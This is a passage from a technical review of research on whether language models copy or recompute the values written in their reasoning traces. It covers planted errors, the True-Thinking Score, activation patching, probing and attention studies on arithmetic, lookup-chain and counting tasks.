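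Von Recum and his co-authors also looked for signs of doubt in the 20 sentences after each change. In undisturbed traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. That share jumped after wrong steps and false statements, then returned to normal within about five sentences. So the models usually dealt with the problem soon after it appeared, and Qwen's late correction of Lloyd's wage may not be typical of models trained to reason.

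The models also wrote more after a wrong step. Eight of the nine wrote traces 9% to 32% longer than the originals, and the ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much. A model that silently recomputed a value within a single step would not need the extra text, so at least part of the recovery probably happened in writing. In a separate test on logic puzzles, adding the word "Wait" after wrong steps and false statements raised the share of solved problems by at most about one percentage point.

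#### A rewrite without errors

When the researchers had another model rephrase the trace up to the cut without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than it did after any wrong step. The rephrasing removed most expressions of doubt, leaving them in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. When the cut came early in the trace, rephrasing also led most of the distilled models to write about 60% less.

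When von Recum and his co-authors had QwQ-32B continue altered traces from two distilled R1 models, which write in a self-questioning style similar to its own, it solved 97% and 98% of the problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved about two thirds, whether it continued its own traces or QwQ's. Here the result depended on which model continued the trace. QwQ's high scores support the idea that its loss on Llama's openings came partly from their style, but this QwQ is a later version than the one Silver tested, so the two results are not directly comparable.

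### A right answer after a wrong trace

Reasoning models sometimes fail to correct a planted error in their reasoning trace but still give the right answer in the response that follows. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, GPT-5 wrote an arithmetic mistake for each problem, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and four models continued reasoning from it. The researchers scored the conclusion of the trace and the final answer separately.

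Three distilled R1 models gave the right answer after a trace that ended in a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems and 41% to 59% of MATH-500 problems. On GSM8K, they corrected the planted error within the trace in fewer than 6% of cases. In one example, a model's trace concluded that the answer was 20 dollars, but its response gave the correct answer, 18. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within the trace in 43% of GSM8K problems and 82% of MATH-500 problems. It gave a right answer after a wrong trace in 20% of GSM8K problems and 11% of MATH-500 problems.

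The distilled models' results seem to contradict the readout experiments, in which small models repeated a wrong last number. But Liu allowed only 32 tokens for the answer, while a reasoning model usually writes a short worked solution after its trace, which gives it room to calculate again. In the distilled-model experiments, the researchers tried to rule this out by making the response begin "Based on my thinking above", and the pattern persisted. That wording may encourage a model to rely on the trace, but it doesn't prevent a fresh calculation. Jia and Mu's distilled R1 model also rarely gave a wrong final answer, although they planted errors in its response, not in the long trace before it.

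When the researchers left the traces unaltered, the models almost never recovered from their own wrong conclusions. A trace with a wrong conclusion was followed by a right answer in at most 1.9% of problems. The researchers take this to mean that the models don't use their ability to correct errors unless someone inserts an error. Selection is a simpler explanation. The planted errors were in problems that the models can mostly solve, whereas the models' own errors occur on problems they find hard, where a second calculation would probably fail too.

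### Recognising a wrong trace and recovering from one

A model that accepts a wrong step may have failed to detect the error, or may have detected it and continued anyway. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests identification and recovery separately in five distilled R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It uses four kinds of unhelpful text, including a complete but wrong solution to the right question.

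To obtain these solutions, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter model attempt each question five times and kept one attempt that ended in a wrong answer. This gave them 1,240 questions in maths, science and programming. In the recognition test, they showed a model the question and the wrong solution, asked whether the solution was correct, and told it not to solve the question. In the recovery test, they prefilled the model's trace with the same wrong solution and let the model continue the trace.

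The models were much worse at judging a wrong solution than at solving the question from scratch. They accepted correct solutions far more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, so they may tend to approve any solution that addresses the right question. In the recovery test, all five lost a large part of their accuracy.

Yang and her co-authors' main conclusion is that models can recognise unhelpful text but can't recover from it. The evidence for this comes mainly from text about a different question, which most models recognised easily. For wrong reasoning, the results don't show that a model knows a value is wrong and uses it anyway.

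They tried two ways to prompt a re-check. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" at the end of the wrong solution raised it by 15 to 34 points, a range that also covers solutions to a slightly altered question. Even then, accuracy reached at most about half of what the models achieved undisturbed. Von Recum found only small gains from "Wait", which fits the difference in how much the two groups planted. Most models recovered from one wrong step without the prompt, but after a finished solution, often with its own confirmation at the end, a model has to reconsider an answer that appears settled.

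Larger models also recovered less often than smaller ones in some of these tests, mainly when the planted text was a short passage about an unrelated question. Yang and her co-authors don't report this pattern for wrong reasoning, so it isn't evidence that larger models copy wrong values more often.

#### Finding the first wrong step

Reasoning models do better when the task is to locate an error. Von Recum and his co-authors tested several models on BIG-Bench Mistake, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution. On multistep arithmetic, GPT-4 found that step in 44% of cases, QwQ-32B in 90% and OpenAI's o3 in 91%.

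Long reasoning may not explain that difference, because GPT-4 is also much older. Two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length and one not, allow a closer comparison. The version trained to reason at length scored 76.4% on arithmetic and 50.8% on sorting words, while the other scored 76.0% and 2.8%. At least in this model, the extra training made almost no difference to finding arithmetic errors in someone else's work.

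According to *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four instruction-trained models without this long-reasoning training often failed to fix an error even when the researchers showed them where it was, reaching the right answer in fewer than 40% of cases.

### The True-Thinking Score

A long trace often states the same result several times, because the model checks it or sums up. A planted error may then have no effect because the model copies the value from another line, a problem that Gao had already raised. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too.

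They treat each sentence as a step and alter it by adding a number between −3 and 3, other than zero, to the quantities in it. If a sentence contains no numbers, they delete it. They stop the trace directly after the tested step, add the words "The final result is" and record the probability that the model gives to the answer it reached after its full trace. The score for a step s is

score(s) = ½ · ( |P(C, s) − P(C, s′)| + |P(C′, s) − P(C′, s′)| ).

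C is the earlier steps as the model wrote them, C′ is the same steps with altered numbers, and s′ is the altered version of s. P is the probability of the original answer. The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is correct. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the numbers before it are wrong.

Suppose the question is only how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 12, and the trace has the line 3 × 12 = 36 followed by a check, 12 + 12 + 12 = 36. These invented probabilities of the answer 36 show why the check needs both tests:

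| | Check intact | Check altered |
|---|---|---|
| First line intact | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| First line altered | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With the first line intact, altering the check changes the probability by 0.01, which suggests that the model ignores it. With the first line altered, the difference is 0.50, so the model uses the check when it has no other correct 36 to copy. The score is ½ · (0.01 + 0.50), or about 0.26. Zhao and his co-authors found that the two values also often differed for the same step in real traces. They take absolute values because a step can push the model away from its answer, and they want to measure how much the model uses a step, whether or not the step helps.

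#### How many steps matter

Most steps scored close to zero. The average score was about 0.03 in a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model working on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. In that model, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and his co-authors call steps with scores of 0.005 or less decorative, and intermediate calculations were the most common type among them.

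Checks could also be decorative. In one trace, a model calculated the side of an octagon as 4.142 inches, wrote "Wait", recalculated it with more decimal places and got the same result. Every step of the recalculation scored below 0.005. In other cases, the earlier steps contained altered numbers and the check was correct, but the model still gave a wrong answer. A written check therefore doesn't prove that the model's answer depends on it.

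Zhao and his co-authors tested whether low-scoring steps are necessary by deleting them and asking for the answer again. Nemotron3-Super-120B, an open model from Nvidia, kept most of its accuracy on competition maths after losing the lower-scoring half of its steps. Deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced its accuracy.

But a low score doesn't show that the model recomputed the value. The researchers never alter the question, so a model can ignore a step because it works from the question or because it had the answer before it wrote anything. Garcia's control, asking the question without a trace, would help separate these cases from redundancy in the trace.

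The score may also miss steps that the model needs later. If the trace of the full pens problem stops after 3 × 12 = 36, a small model may give little probability to 54 whether the line contains 36 or 38. Both differences would be close to zero, although the next line depends on the 36. This could partly explain why later steps had higher scores on average. Because the model must answer immediately, it also cannot re-check its work, which is the behaviour that long training adds.

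### The newest models tested

The True-Thinking Score has been applied to the most recent models in these studies: Kimi-K2.6 (about a trillion parameters), Qwen3.6-35B and Nemotron3-Super-120B. On competition maths, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The share of such steps tended to be smaller in larger models, but it was smaller in Nemotron3-Super-120B than in the much larger Kimi-K2.6.

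These figures measure how much an immediate answer depends on single steps. They don't show whether Kimi-K2.6 would follow a planted error if it could keep writing, or how many steps it would take to detect one. Experiments that let a model continue its own altered trace have covered only older open models, such as R1, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-4B. Even with an altered trace, R1 was close to its undisturbed accuracy on GSM8K, so these problems leave little room to detect an improvement in its successors.

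Yang and her co-authors could not run their recovery test on closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the developers don't give outsiders access to the models' traces. A researcher can still show such a model an altered solution in a new turn, as Cui and colleagues did, but this gives weaker evidence than prefilling does.

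## Exchanging the hidden states at a written value

When an experimenter changes 36 to 38 in a trace, the model reads a different text, and any part of the network can react to it. Such an edit shows whether the written value matters, but not where the model gets it. Activation patching leaves the text unchanged and replaces the hidden states at the written value with states from another run. If the next step uses the other run's value, the model was reading the value from those tokens rather than recomputing it.

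### Swapping one value between two problems

For the pens problem, a researcher could use a partner problem in which the shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens, gives 10 away and sells the rest at 3 dollars each. The partner's trace is 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 10 = 38, 38 × 3 = 114. The experiment has four steps.

1. Run the model on the partner problem and store the hidden states at the two tokens of 48, after a chosen layer.
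2. Run the model on the original problem, with its trace up to 3 × 12 = 36.
3. While the model processes the two tokens of 36, replace their states after the same layer with the stored ones.
4. Let the model continue and read its answer.

The text still contains 36. If the model copies from the patched tokens, it computes 48 − 9 = 39 and 39 × 2 = 78. If it multiplies 3 × 12 again, or finds the 36 somewhere else, it answers 54. Neither problem has the answer 78, so the model is very unlikely to reach it without combining the partner's 48 with the original problem's remaining steps.

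The patch affects only the layers above it. In the layers below, the states at these tokens still encode 36, and attention can carry that information to later tokens. Researchers therefore repeat the patch at several layers.

### Why a change in accuracy is weaker evidence

Many studies don't predict a specific answer after the exchange. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the standard form, in which researchers take a state from a run that gives the right answer, put it into a run that fails on a perturbed input, and measure how much accuracy recovers. This helps show which parts of a network matter, but it is weak evidence of what a particular state contains.

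Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used accuracy in this way on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solved only 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems when they had to answer without writing steps. The researchers then took the hidden state of a single token from a step-by-step trace and patched it into the end of the direct-answer prompt for the same question. They tried every token of the trace, at about half of the layers. In more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, even when the trace had ended in a wrong one.

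A patch that produces the right answer doesn't necessarily mean that the patched state contains it. States from tokens that state a result, such as the 13 in 16 − 3 = 13, led to the right answer in only 19.2% of patches for Llama and 11.9% for Qwen, compared with 41.8% and 47.4% for states from verbs. Patches from verbs and names also more often made the model write out a solution, so a state taken from a verb may simply switch the model from answering immediately to working step by step. When the researchers replaced the states behind the successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still produced the right answer.

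A known-target test largely avoids these problems, because noise or a change of writing style can make a model right or wrong but will rarely make it produce exactly the target, 78.

### Patching the steps of a lookup chain

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran a known-target test on steps the models had written themselves. Their prompts list facts of the form "The r of X is Y" about invented words, so the models can't know the answers from training. Each question gives a starting word and two to six relations to follow. The model writes one line per step and then its answer.

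Suppose the key of Dalvo is Merrik, the gate of Merrik is Tosun and the lamp of Tosun is Velk. A model asked for the lamp of the gate of the key of Dalvo should write Merrik, Tosun and Velk. For each step, the researchers made a version of the problem with one fact changed. In this example, the key of Dalvo might be Brenn instead. The original prompt also contains facts that lead from Brenn to, say, Sulm and then Garop, so the model can finish the altered chain without new information.

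They ran the altered problem, stored the states at the tokens where the model wrote Brenn, and replaced the states at Merrik in the original run with them. The model then continued by itself. They counted a patch as a success only if the final answer was Garop, and they call a step that passes this test causally load-bearing.

They used only runs in which the model had originally answered correctly in the right format. This left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, and 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

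| Intervention | Answer changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| States at the stated step, layer 4 | 78.3% |
| States at the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% |
| The same states at a random other place | 8.9% to 12.5% |
| States at the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| States replaced after the model had answered | 0% |
| States of a word from an unrelated problem | 1% to 15% (answer changed to that word) |
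| Stated word replaced in the text | 88.2% |

The random placement shows how often the patched states lead to the target without being at the right step. The unrelated word tests whether patching makes the model output whatever word it receives. Patching the fact in the prompt estimates the method's maximum effect, because the model then writes its whole trace from the altered fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say that the stated steps carry about 96% of this maximum, but their printed rates give about 93%.

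For most steps, the model used the word it had just written for the next lookup. The remaining 23% are not all cases of recomputation. In up to 19% of patches the answer changed to something other than the target, so the model kept its original answer in between 4% and 23% of patches. Even when the model kept its answer, it may have read the original word from a layer below the patch instead of following the chain again from the start.

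### Why editing the text changed more answers

On the same steps, changing the word in the text led to the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching at layer 8. In 111 cases only the text edit produced that answer, and in 14 only the patch did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model's answer depends on its stated steps. They reason that the model may just be rereading a transcript that the edit has made inconsistent.

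This objection is not convincing on the question of copying, because a model that rereads its transcript and uses a word from it is copying, whichever layers do the reading.

The patching method probably also explains part of the gap. A text edit changes the state at a word in every layer, whereas a patch at layer 8 leaves the lower layers unchanged. The researchers limited each word to three tokens, but the original and altered words could still differ in length, and then the patch covered only part of the word. Patching the underlying fact was supposed to set the upper limit, but it worked in only 83% of cases. The text edit exceeded that limit by 5 points, so this kind of patch seems unable to close almost half of the gap.

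The gap between text edits and patching fell from 20.2 points on two-step chains to 6.6 points on six-step chains. Patching worked in 75% to 79% of cases at every length, so the gap narrowed because text edits became less effective on longer chains. A technical loss in patching should lower its success by a similar proportion at every length, so it doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers take the pattern to mean that text edits overstate dependence most where the model performs best. Short chains may instead give a model fewer chances to go wrong after a visible edit, but then patching should also have worked better on them.

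Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer after 54.8% of patches, and the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step chains to 29.7% on six-step chains. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the weaker model's steps turn into narration as problems get harder. But text edits also became much less effective on longer chains, with success rates only 9 to 19 points above patching at each length. At six steps, even changing the written word produced the predicted answer in fewer than half the cases.

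A simpler explanation is that the small model often failed to complete the altered chain. The researchers selected runs in which it followed the original facts correctly, but this doesn't show that it could follow the facts leading from the altered word. They don't report, for each chain length, how often the model kept its original answer and how often it gave an unrelated one. The fall to 30% therefore doesn't show that the model recomputed more or ignored what it had written.

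### When an intermediate result becomes readable

In lookup chains, each step is a retrieval. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues studied arithmetic, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, first published in 2024 and in final form in 2026. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", where every value is a single digit. Three worked examples in the prompt teach the model a fixed format, in which it writes:

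A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6.

They first asked when the hidden states begin to encode B and A. For every token position and layer, they trained a linear probe on 10,000 problems to predict the value from the hidden state there, then tested it on 2,000 others that contained none of the same sums. They counted a value as derived at the first position where a probe was right more than 90% of the time.

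Before the trace, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in 17.9%. During the trace, probe accuracy exceeded 90% for B around the line B = 5 and for A around the final line. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same timing, with B readable before the trace in 29% to 67% of problems. A value given directly in the question, such as B = 2, was readable from the start. A variable that the problem never needed was readable in at most 44% of cases.

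*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found similar timing on systems of equations without training a probe. Its method passes a hidden state through the model's own output layer and checks which number ranks highest. When the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states directly before the model wrote it.

#### Patching the question and the earlier lines

Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test which earlier text the model depends on. They divided the text into equations and the network into blocks of four layers, then replaced all the hidden states for one equation in one block with those from a partner problem. They kept the trace fixed up to the tested token and had the model generate only that token. They counted the patch as a success if the token changed to the partner's.

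Patching the trace strongly affected the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. Each step depended mainly on the most recent line that stated what it needed. To write the 5 in B = 5, the model used the copy of 2 + 3 it had just written in the trace, and patching 2 + 3 in the question changed almost nothing. This pattern was clearest in the Qwen models, except for one trained for mathematics. In models from other families, this step also depended weakly on the question.

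The most relevant result for copying concerns the 5 in A = 1 + 5. If the model recomputed B here, the 5 should depend on the line B = 2 + 3 in the trace, which contains the operands. Kudo and colleagues found a strong effect only from the line B = 5 and concluded that the model reuses the stored result. This is good evidence for copying at this step, but it is the easiest kind of copying, because in this format the model writes the digit again before using it.

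The test on the final answer is harder to interpret. In one pair, the original problem has A = 2 + B and B = 4, which gives 6, and the partner has A = 1 + B and B = 6, which gives 7. A model that took only B from the partner would answer 2 + 6 = 8. Only 7 counts as a success, so the success rate can exclude a patch that transfers one value but not the whole problem.

### Probes that read copied digits

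Merin questions what the probing results can show. A state late in a prompt also holds traces of the operands, so a probe may predict B from them even if the model has never added them. Sometimes one operand is nearly enough to predict B. For example, if B is a single-digit sum and the second operand is 8, B must be 8 or 9.

To find out how much of this copied material reaches the end of a prompt, Merin made ten versions of each word problem that differed only in the last digit of one number. Any difference between the ten states at the end of the prompt must come from that digit. An ordinary probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified the digit in only 12% to 27% of cases across four models, where guessing gives 10%. When Merin subtracted the average of the ten states from each state, a probe averaged at least 79% accuracy on each of the four models. Training the ordinary probe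 on 45,000 questions raised its best score to only 52%.

So a probe can fail on a value that is certainly present. This matters for Kudo and colleagues, who treat probe accuracy below 90% before the trace as a sign that the model has not yet derived the value. On their task, an ordinary probe at the last token of the question read the first operand of B correctly in 59% of cases, while comparing near-identical prompts recovered it every time. The 90% rule would therefore wrongly imply that the operand was absent from the state.

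The opposite error is also possible. In Merin's re-test with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe read B in 64% of problems before the trace, higher than the original 50.5%. Merin then compared probes on the hidden states with probes that received only the operands' digits. The hidden states gave better predictions by 12 to 38 percentage points, so the model had combined the operands in some way. (These probes predicted the remainder of B after division by 5.)

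Combining the operands isn't necessarily computing B, so Merin used pairs of problems that differed only in whether B's equation had a plus or a minus. A state that encodes the computed B should contain more information about the sum than the difference on plus problems, and the reverse on minus problems. Before the trace, the states contained more information about the difference on both kinds of problem, and only a small part of this information depended on the operation. Merin considers this result unclear, because the same test also gave an unclear result three tokens before the model wrote B correctly.

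### Replacing only the value's own directions

Patching a whole state replaces everything in it, including copies of the operands. To test whether the model uses B itself, Merin replaced only the part of the state that encodes B. Averaging the states for each value of B shows in which directions they differ as B changes. If the columns of a matrix U hold these directions, the patched state is

h_new = h + U · Uᵀ · (h′ − h),

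where h is the original state and h′ the partner's. The product U · Uᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions, so the rest of h stays the same. Before patching, Merin also removed from U any overlap with the directions that encode the copied operands. Merin calls this intervention a clamp.

The first tests used a shorter trace format, such as "b = 5, a = 6", in which the model writes b and then uses it to calculate a. Merin replaced the directions for b in the hidden state at its written digit with those from a partner problem. In 81% of 1,000 pairs, a changed to the value implied by the partner's b, while replacing the same number of random directions never had this effect. Replacing the whole hidden state changed a in this way in 89% of pairs. The model mostly used the written value, although it could easily have recomputed b, because the original operands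 were still in the question and the sum was trivial for it.

Merin warns that this result is almost guaranteed, because the patch changes the encoding of b at the token where b is written. The result mainly shows that the method detects a value that is used four tokens away. The more informative tests were at the end of b's equation in the question, before the model had written b.

| Part replaced at the end of b's equation | Model then wrote the partner's b |
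|---|---|
| Whole state | 96% |
| Directions for the copied operand only | 96% |
| Directions for b, including overlap with the operand | 30% |
| Directions for b, without that overlap | 2% |

Almost all of the 30% effect came from the operand, which this token spells out. The model copied the operand from there and did the sum later. Without the control for copies, the effect would look like evidence that the model had worked out b while reading the question. The remaining 2% is a fairly reliable sign that b itself played little part, since the control left 75% to 85% of b's directions in place. In small models that Merin trained for the purpose, this kind of clamp could detect a value when it kept 55% or more of the value's directions.

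A value can also be readable from a hidden state without affecting the output. In the capital-city task from the first section, a simple readout identified the unwritten country at the last token of the prompt in 92% to 100% of cases from layer 12 on. But exchanging the whole state at that token had no effect on the answer at layers up to 20. The model was taking the country from the state at the city's name.

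### What remains of Kudo and colleagues' conclusions

Their main claim is that models calculate intermediate results while writing the trace, not while reading the question. Merin's clearest results agree with this. In the original format, replacing the state at the end of b's equation in the question, or at the end of the prompt, never changed the value the model wrote for b. This was a preliminary check of only 40 pairs, but it fits the earlier finding that the model works from the equation it has restated in the trace.

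The claim also holds for an intermediate result when the model answers without writing steps. In Merin's experiment, described in the first section, replacing the states between b's equation and the answer almost never transferred the partner's b. The two problems in each pair had the same answer but different values of b and of the other operand, so a transferred b would have produced an answer that neither problem had. This design avoids the scoring problem in the original patching test.

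It is not yet known whether the model already holds b before it starts the trace. The probe can't settle this because it may be reading the operands, and the comparison of plus and minus problems was unclear. A patch that has no effect shows only that the model didn't use a value from that position, not that the value was absent.

The model may also form a weak early version of the final answer. In a second version of the direct-answer experiment, the paired problems had different answers, so the experiment could also detect a finished answer that the model carried forward. The partner's answer appeared in about 8% of pairs. A later analysis traced most of this to the equals sign just before the answer. Whether that contradicts Kudo and colleagues depends on whether the equals sign belongs to the question or to the output, and in their format it belongs to the output.

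Kudo and colleagues also call the written trace a faithful reflection of the model's computation. Their patching supports this for a format in which the model writes out every operand and result. Merin re-tested only one of their nine models, on one of five types of problem. Neither study shows that a model giving an ordinary explanation would write down everything it uses.

### What patching can't settle

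In the early layers, the hidden state at a token still mostly encodes the token itself, so exchanging it there is nearly the same experiment as exchanging the word in the text. In a study of clinical notes, *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) found that exchanging states over eight tokens had the same effect from the first layers to layer 16. The paper concludes that the patch replaced little more than the eight words.

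The main layer in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's experiment may have the same problem. Patching at layer 8 worked almost as often as at layer 4, and they acknowledge that early patches partly amount to replacing the word. Patching at later layers doesn't solve this. By layer 20 the patches no longer changed the answer, probably because information about the value had already reached later tokens. A text edit and an early patch can both show that the model uses a written value, but neither shows whether the hidden states represent anything beyond the word itself.

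Like a planted error, a patch can have no effect because the model reads the same value elsewhere in the trace. To claim that the model recomputes the value, a researcher would have to replace every written copy and show that patching the operands changes the result.

The evidence also comes from easy, artificial tasks. With single-digit sums and lookups over invented words, researchers know exactly what a patch should change, but these tasks leave out multi-digit calculations, where models seem to rely most on their traces. Kudo and colleagues generated one token at a time in a fixed trace, so their models couldn't go back and check a value. The known-target results at written steps come from models with at most 7 billion parameters in the experiments by Merin and by Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, and at most 34 billion in Kudo and colleagues' wider set. The test also requires access to a model's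 hidden states, so outsiders can't repeat it on closed models.

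## Attention and attribution: which earlier tokens the model read

Activation patching can show that the model uses the states at certain tokens, but the researcher first has to guess which tokens to patch. Attention weights, which the model computes anyway, may help narrow the choice. Suppose a model has written 3 × 12 = 36 and is about to subtract 9. If one head puts 70% of its weight on the 36, the model may have copied the 36, but the weight alone doesn't prove that it did.

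Attention weights only show where information could have come from. A large weight has little effect if the head's matrix W reduces the state at that position to almost nothing. Models also tend to put weight on the first tokens of a text, whatever those tokens contain. A state can also carry information from earlier positions, so a head that attends to the 36 may be picking up information about the 3 and the 12. Even if a head does deliver the 36, later layers may not use it, or may get the same number from another head.

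Stronger tests stop the model from using certain tokens and measure what changes.

| Method | What the researcher does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention | Sets the weights that later tokens give to the chosen tokens to zero | The model finds the same information elsewhere in the text |
| Erasing states | Sets the hidden states at the chosen tokens to zero but keeps their positions | The zeros disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the missing information |
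| Removing text | Deletes the tokens and runs the model on what remains | Later tokens move, and the text may no longer make sense |

The researcher can then check whether the final answer changes, or measure how much less probable the original continuation becomes. The second method detects smaller effects, but it also picks up wording changes unrelated to the value.

### Attention while a model counts letters

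Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models sequences of 20 to 60 letters, one letter per conversational turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. The models answered each sequence once directly and once after writing a trace. Each of the seven conditions had 200 sequences.

A regression that predicts the model's preference between the two letters from the letter at each position shows which letters affected the answer. Every target letter should have equal influence. In direct answers, the last few letters had far more influence than the rest, and the models did about as well as guessing. After a trace, the influence was nearly the same at every position.

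The attention weights showed no such change. In the four models with recorded attention, most of the attention to letters from the position that produced the answer went to the first and last letters, with or without a trace. After a trace, the middle letters affected the answer even though that position hardly attended to them, so its attention weights alone would have been misleading about what the answer depended on.

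The missing step seems to be in the trace. For one 20-letter trial from each of the four models, Xue and colleagues plotted attention from every token of the trace to the original letters. The attention moved through the letters in order as the model counted. In the trial from Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model, it moved through them a second time when the model re-checked its count. The Qwen3.5-4B trial had one pass and no re-check. When the models gave their answers, part of their attention went to the counts and conclusions they had already written.

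The second pass looks like recomputation in writing, because the model returned to letters it had already counted. However, the evidence is four trials that the researchers chose as illustrations. They write that most other trials they inspected looked similar, but give no number. They also plotted only heads that put a lot of weight on the letters, and rescaled the weights so that each token's attention to the letters added up to one. A token that gave the letters 2% of its attention could therefore look the same as one that gave them 90%.

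They acknowledge that attention weights don't establish causal influence. They also can't rule out that the models had already counted the letters while reading them, and that writing a trace only helped them use that count. They suggest altering the written counts to see whether the answer changes, but did not run that experiment.

### Erasing the records or the trace

Shan and colleagues did intervene, using the record-counting task from the first section, in which each record gave a city and a score. Most of the interventions used passages of about 10,000 tokens. Across twelve groups of models and passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, writing a trace raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

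The most direct test of where the count comes from used Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with 100 passages per model, each containing one to ten records. The researchers kept the trace the model had written and asked only for the final count. At every layer, they set the hidden states to zero for the records in the passage in one condition, and for the whole trace in another.

| What they erased | Qwen3-8B, correct counts | Gemma-4-E4B, correct counts |
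|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 70% |
| The records in the passage | 97% | 70% |
| The whole trace | 1% | 15% |

Once the list existed, the models no longer needed the records to give the total. If they had counted the records again before answering, erasing them should have lowered accuracy. In the pens problem, this would be like hiding the 3 and the 12 after the model has written 36 and finding that it still answers correctly.

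When the same models have to answer without a trace, they do read the records at the answer position. Shan and colleagues found heads there that spread their attention over all the records. Switching off 32 of these heads in Qwen changed the count by an average of 55% of the true number, and switching off 6 in Gemma changed it by 25%. Switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4% in Qwen and 6% in Gemma. So the models can read the records at that point, but they don't seem to rely on them after a trace.

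The result for the erased trace is harder to interpret. The records were still in the passage, and models that answer directly usually get small counts right, with a median accuracy of 100% across the twelve groups for three records in a 1,000-token passage. If the models had gone back to the records, their accuracy should have been higher than 1%. Perhaps they don't go back to the passage after a trace, or perhaps a long stretch of zeros disrupts them so much that they can't. The experiment didn't include a condition that erased an equally long piece of irrelevant text.

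The test also doesn't show how the models got the total from the trace, because erasing the whole trace removes any item numbers along with the listed records. If the trace numbers its items, the model only has to repeat the last number. Otherwise it has to count the items or keep a running total. In a separate experiment, the researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode and had them write the records as unnumbered bullet points. Qwen listed every record and gave the right total in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma did so in 229, so at least these models can get the total without written numbers.

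### How the model finds the next record

The passage matters much more while the model is still writing the list. For each attention head h, Shan and colleagues measured how much weight it put on the next record just before the model wrote that record:

T(h) = Σ a_h(q, s), over all tokens s of the next record,

where q is the position just before the new item. The score lies between zero and one. In a selected passage with ten records, one head in Qwen gave the next record about 90% of the attention that it paid to any record.

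To test whether the models need such heads, they switched off the 128 highest-scoring of Qwen's 1,152 heads, and 6 of the 56 Gemma heads that can attend to the whole text. The heads stayed off for the rest of the trace. The table shows the rise in failure rate, in percentage points, compared with undisturbed runs.

| | Qwen, high-scoring heads | Qwen, random heads | Gemma, high-scoring heads | Gemma, random heads |
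|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next record wrong | 60 | 10 | 80 | 7 |
| Final count wrong | 100 | 37 | 100 | 57 |

These figures come from one list item in each of ten passages, so each case changes a figure by ten percentage points. The effect on the next record is still clear. The final count is a weaker measure because switching off random heads also disrupted it in many cases. Like Liu's first head ablations, this test set the heads' output to zero, so it has the same weakness.

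The two models also differ in how many heads they rely on. Gemma got one item in ten right after a single head was switched off, while Qwen still named the next record at least nine times in ten with 64 heads off. In the few Qwen runs examined, other heads in later layers had put more weight on the next record. If those heads took over, the lack of change after switching off one head doesn't show that the head had no role.

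#### Moving the model along its list

The model also has to determine which record comes next. Shan and colleagues tested whether it does this from the items already on its list, using lists of ten unnumbered records. They replaced the hidden states at, say, the third item with those from the fourth. If the states encode how far the model has got in the list, it should skip the fourth record and write the fifth.

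Qwen skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers patched in the item's own states as a control, Qwen never skipped ahead and Gemma did so in 2 trials. In nearly all successful trials, the item after that was also correct without another patch. The reverse exchange made the model repeat an already listed record in 29 trials for Qwen and 22 for Gemma. Gemma usually continued correctly from there, but Qwen did so in only 5 of the 29 trials.

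So the models find their place in the passage from what they have just written, without comparing the whole list with the passage each time. The researchers describe the patched states as a counter that the model updates, but they note that the patches also transfer the name of the city. A model that looked for the record after the last city it named would behave the same way without counting.

A small experiment suggests that training on written lists teaches models to look up items one at a time. Shan and colleagues trained two small four-layer networks to count characters in scrambled text. One learned from examples that list the characters before the total. It reached 95% accuracy and developed heads that attend to the next character on the list. The other learned from examples that give only the total, reached 21%, and developed heads that attend to many characters at once.

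### Blocking a written carry

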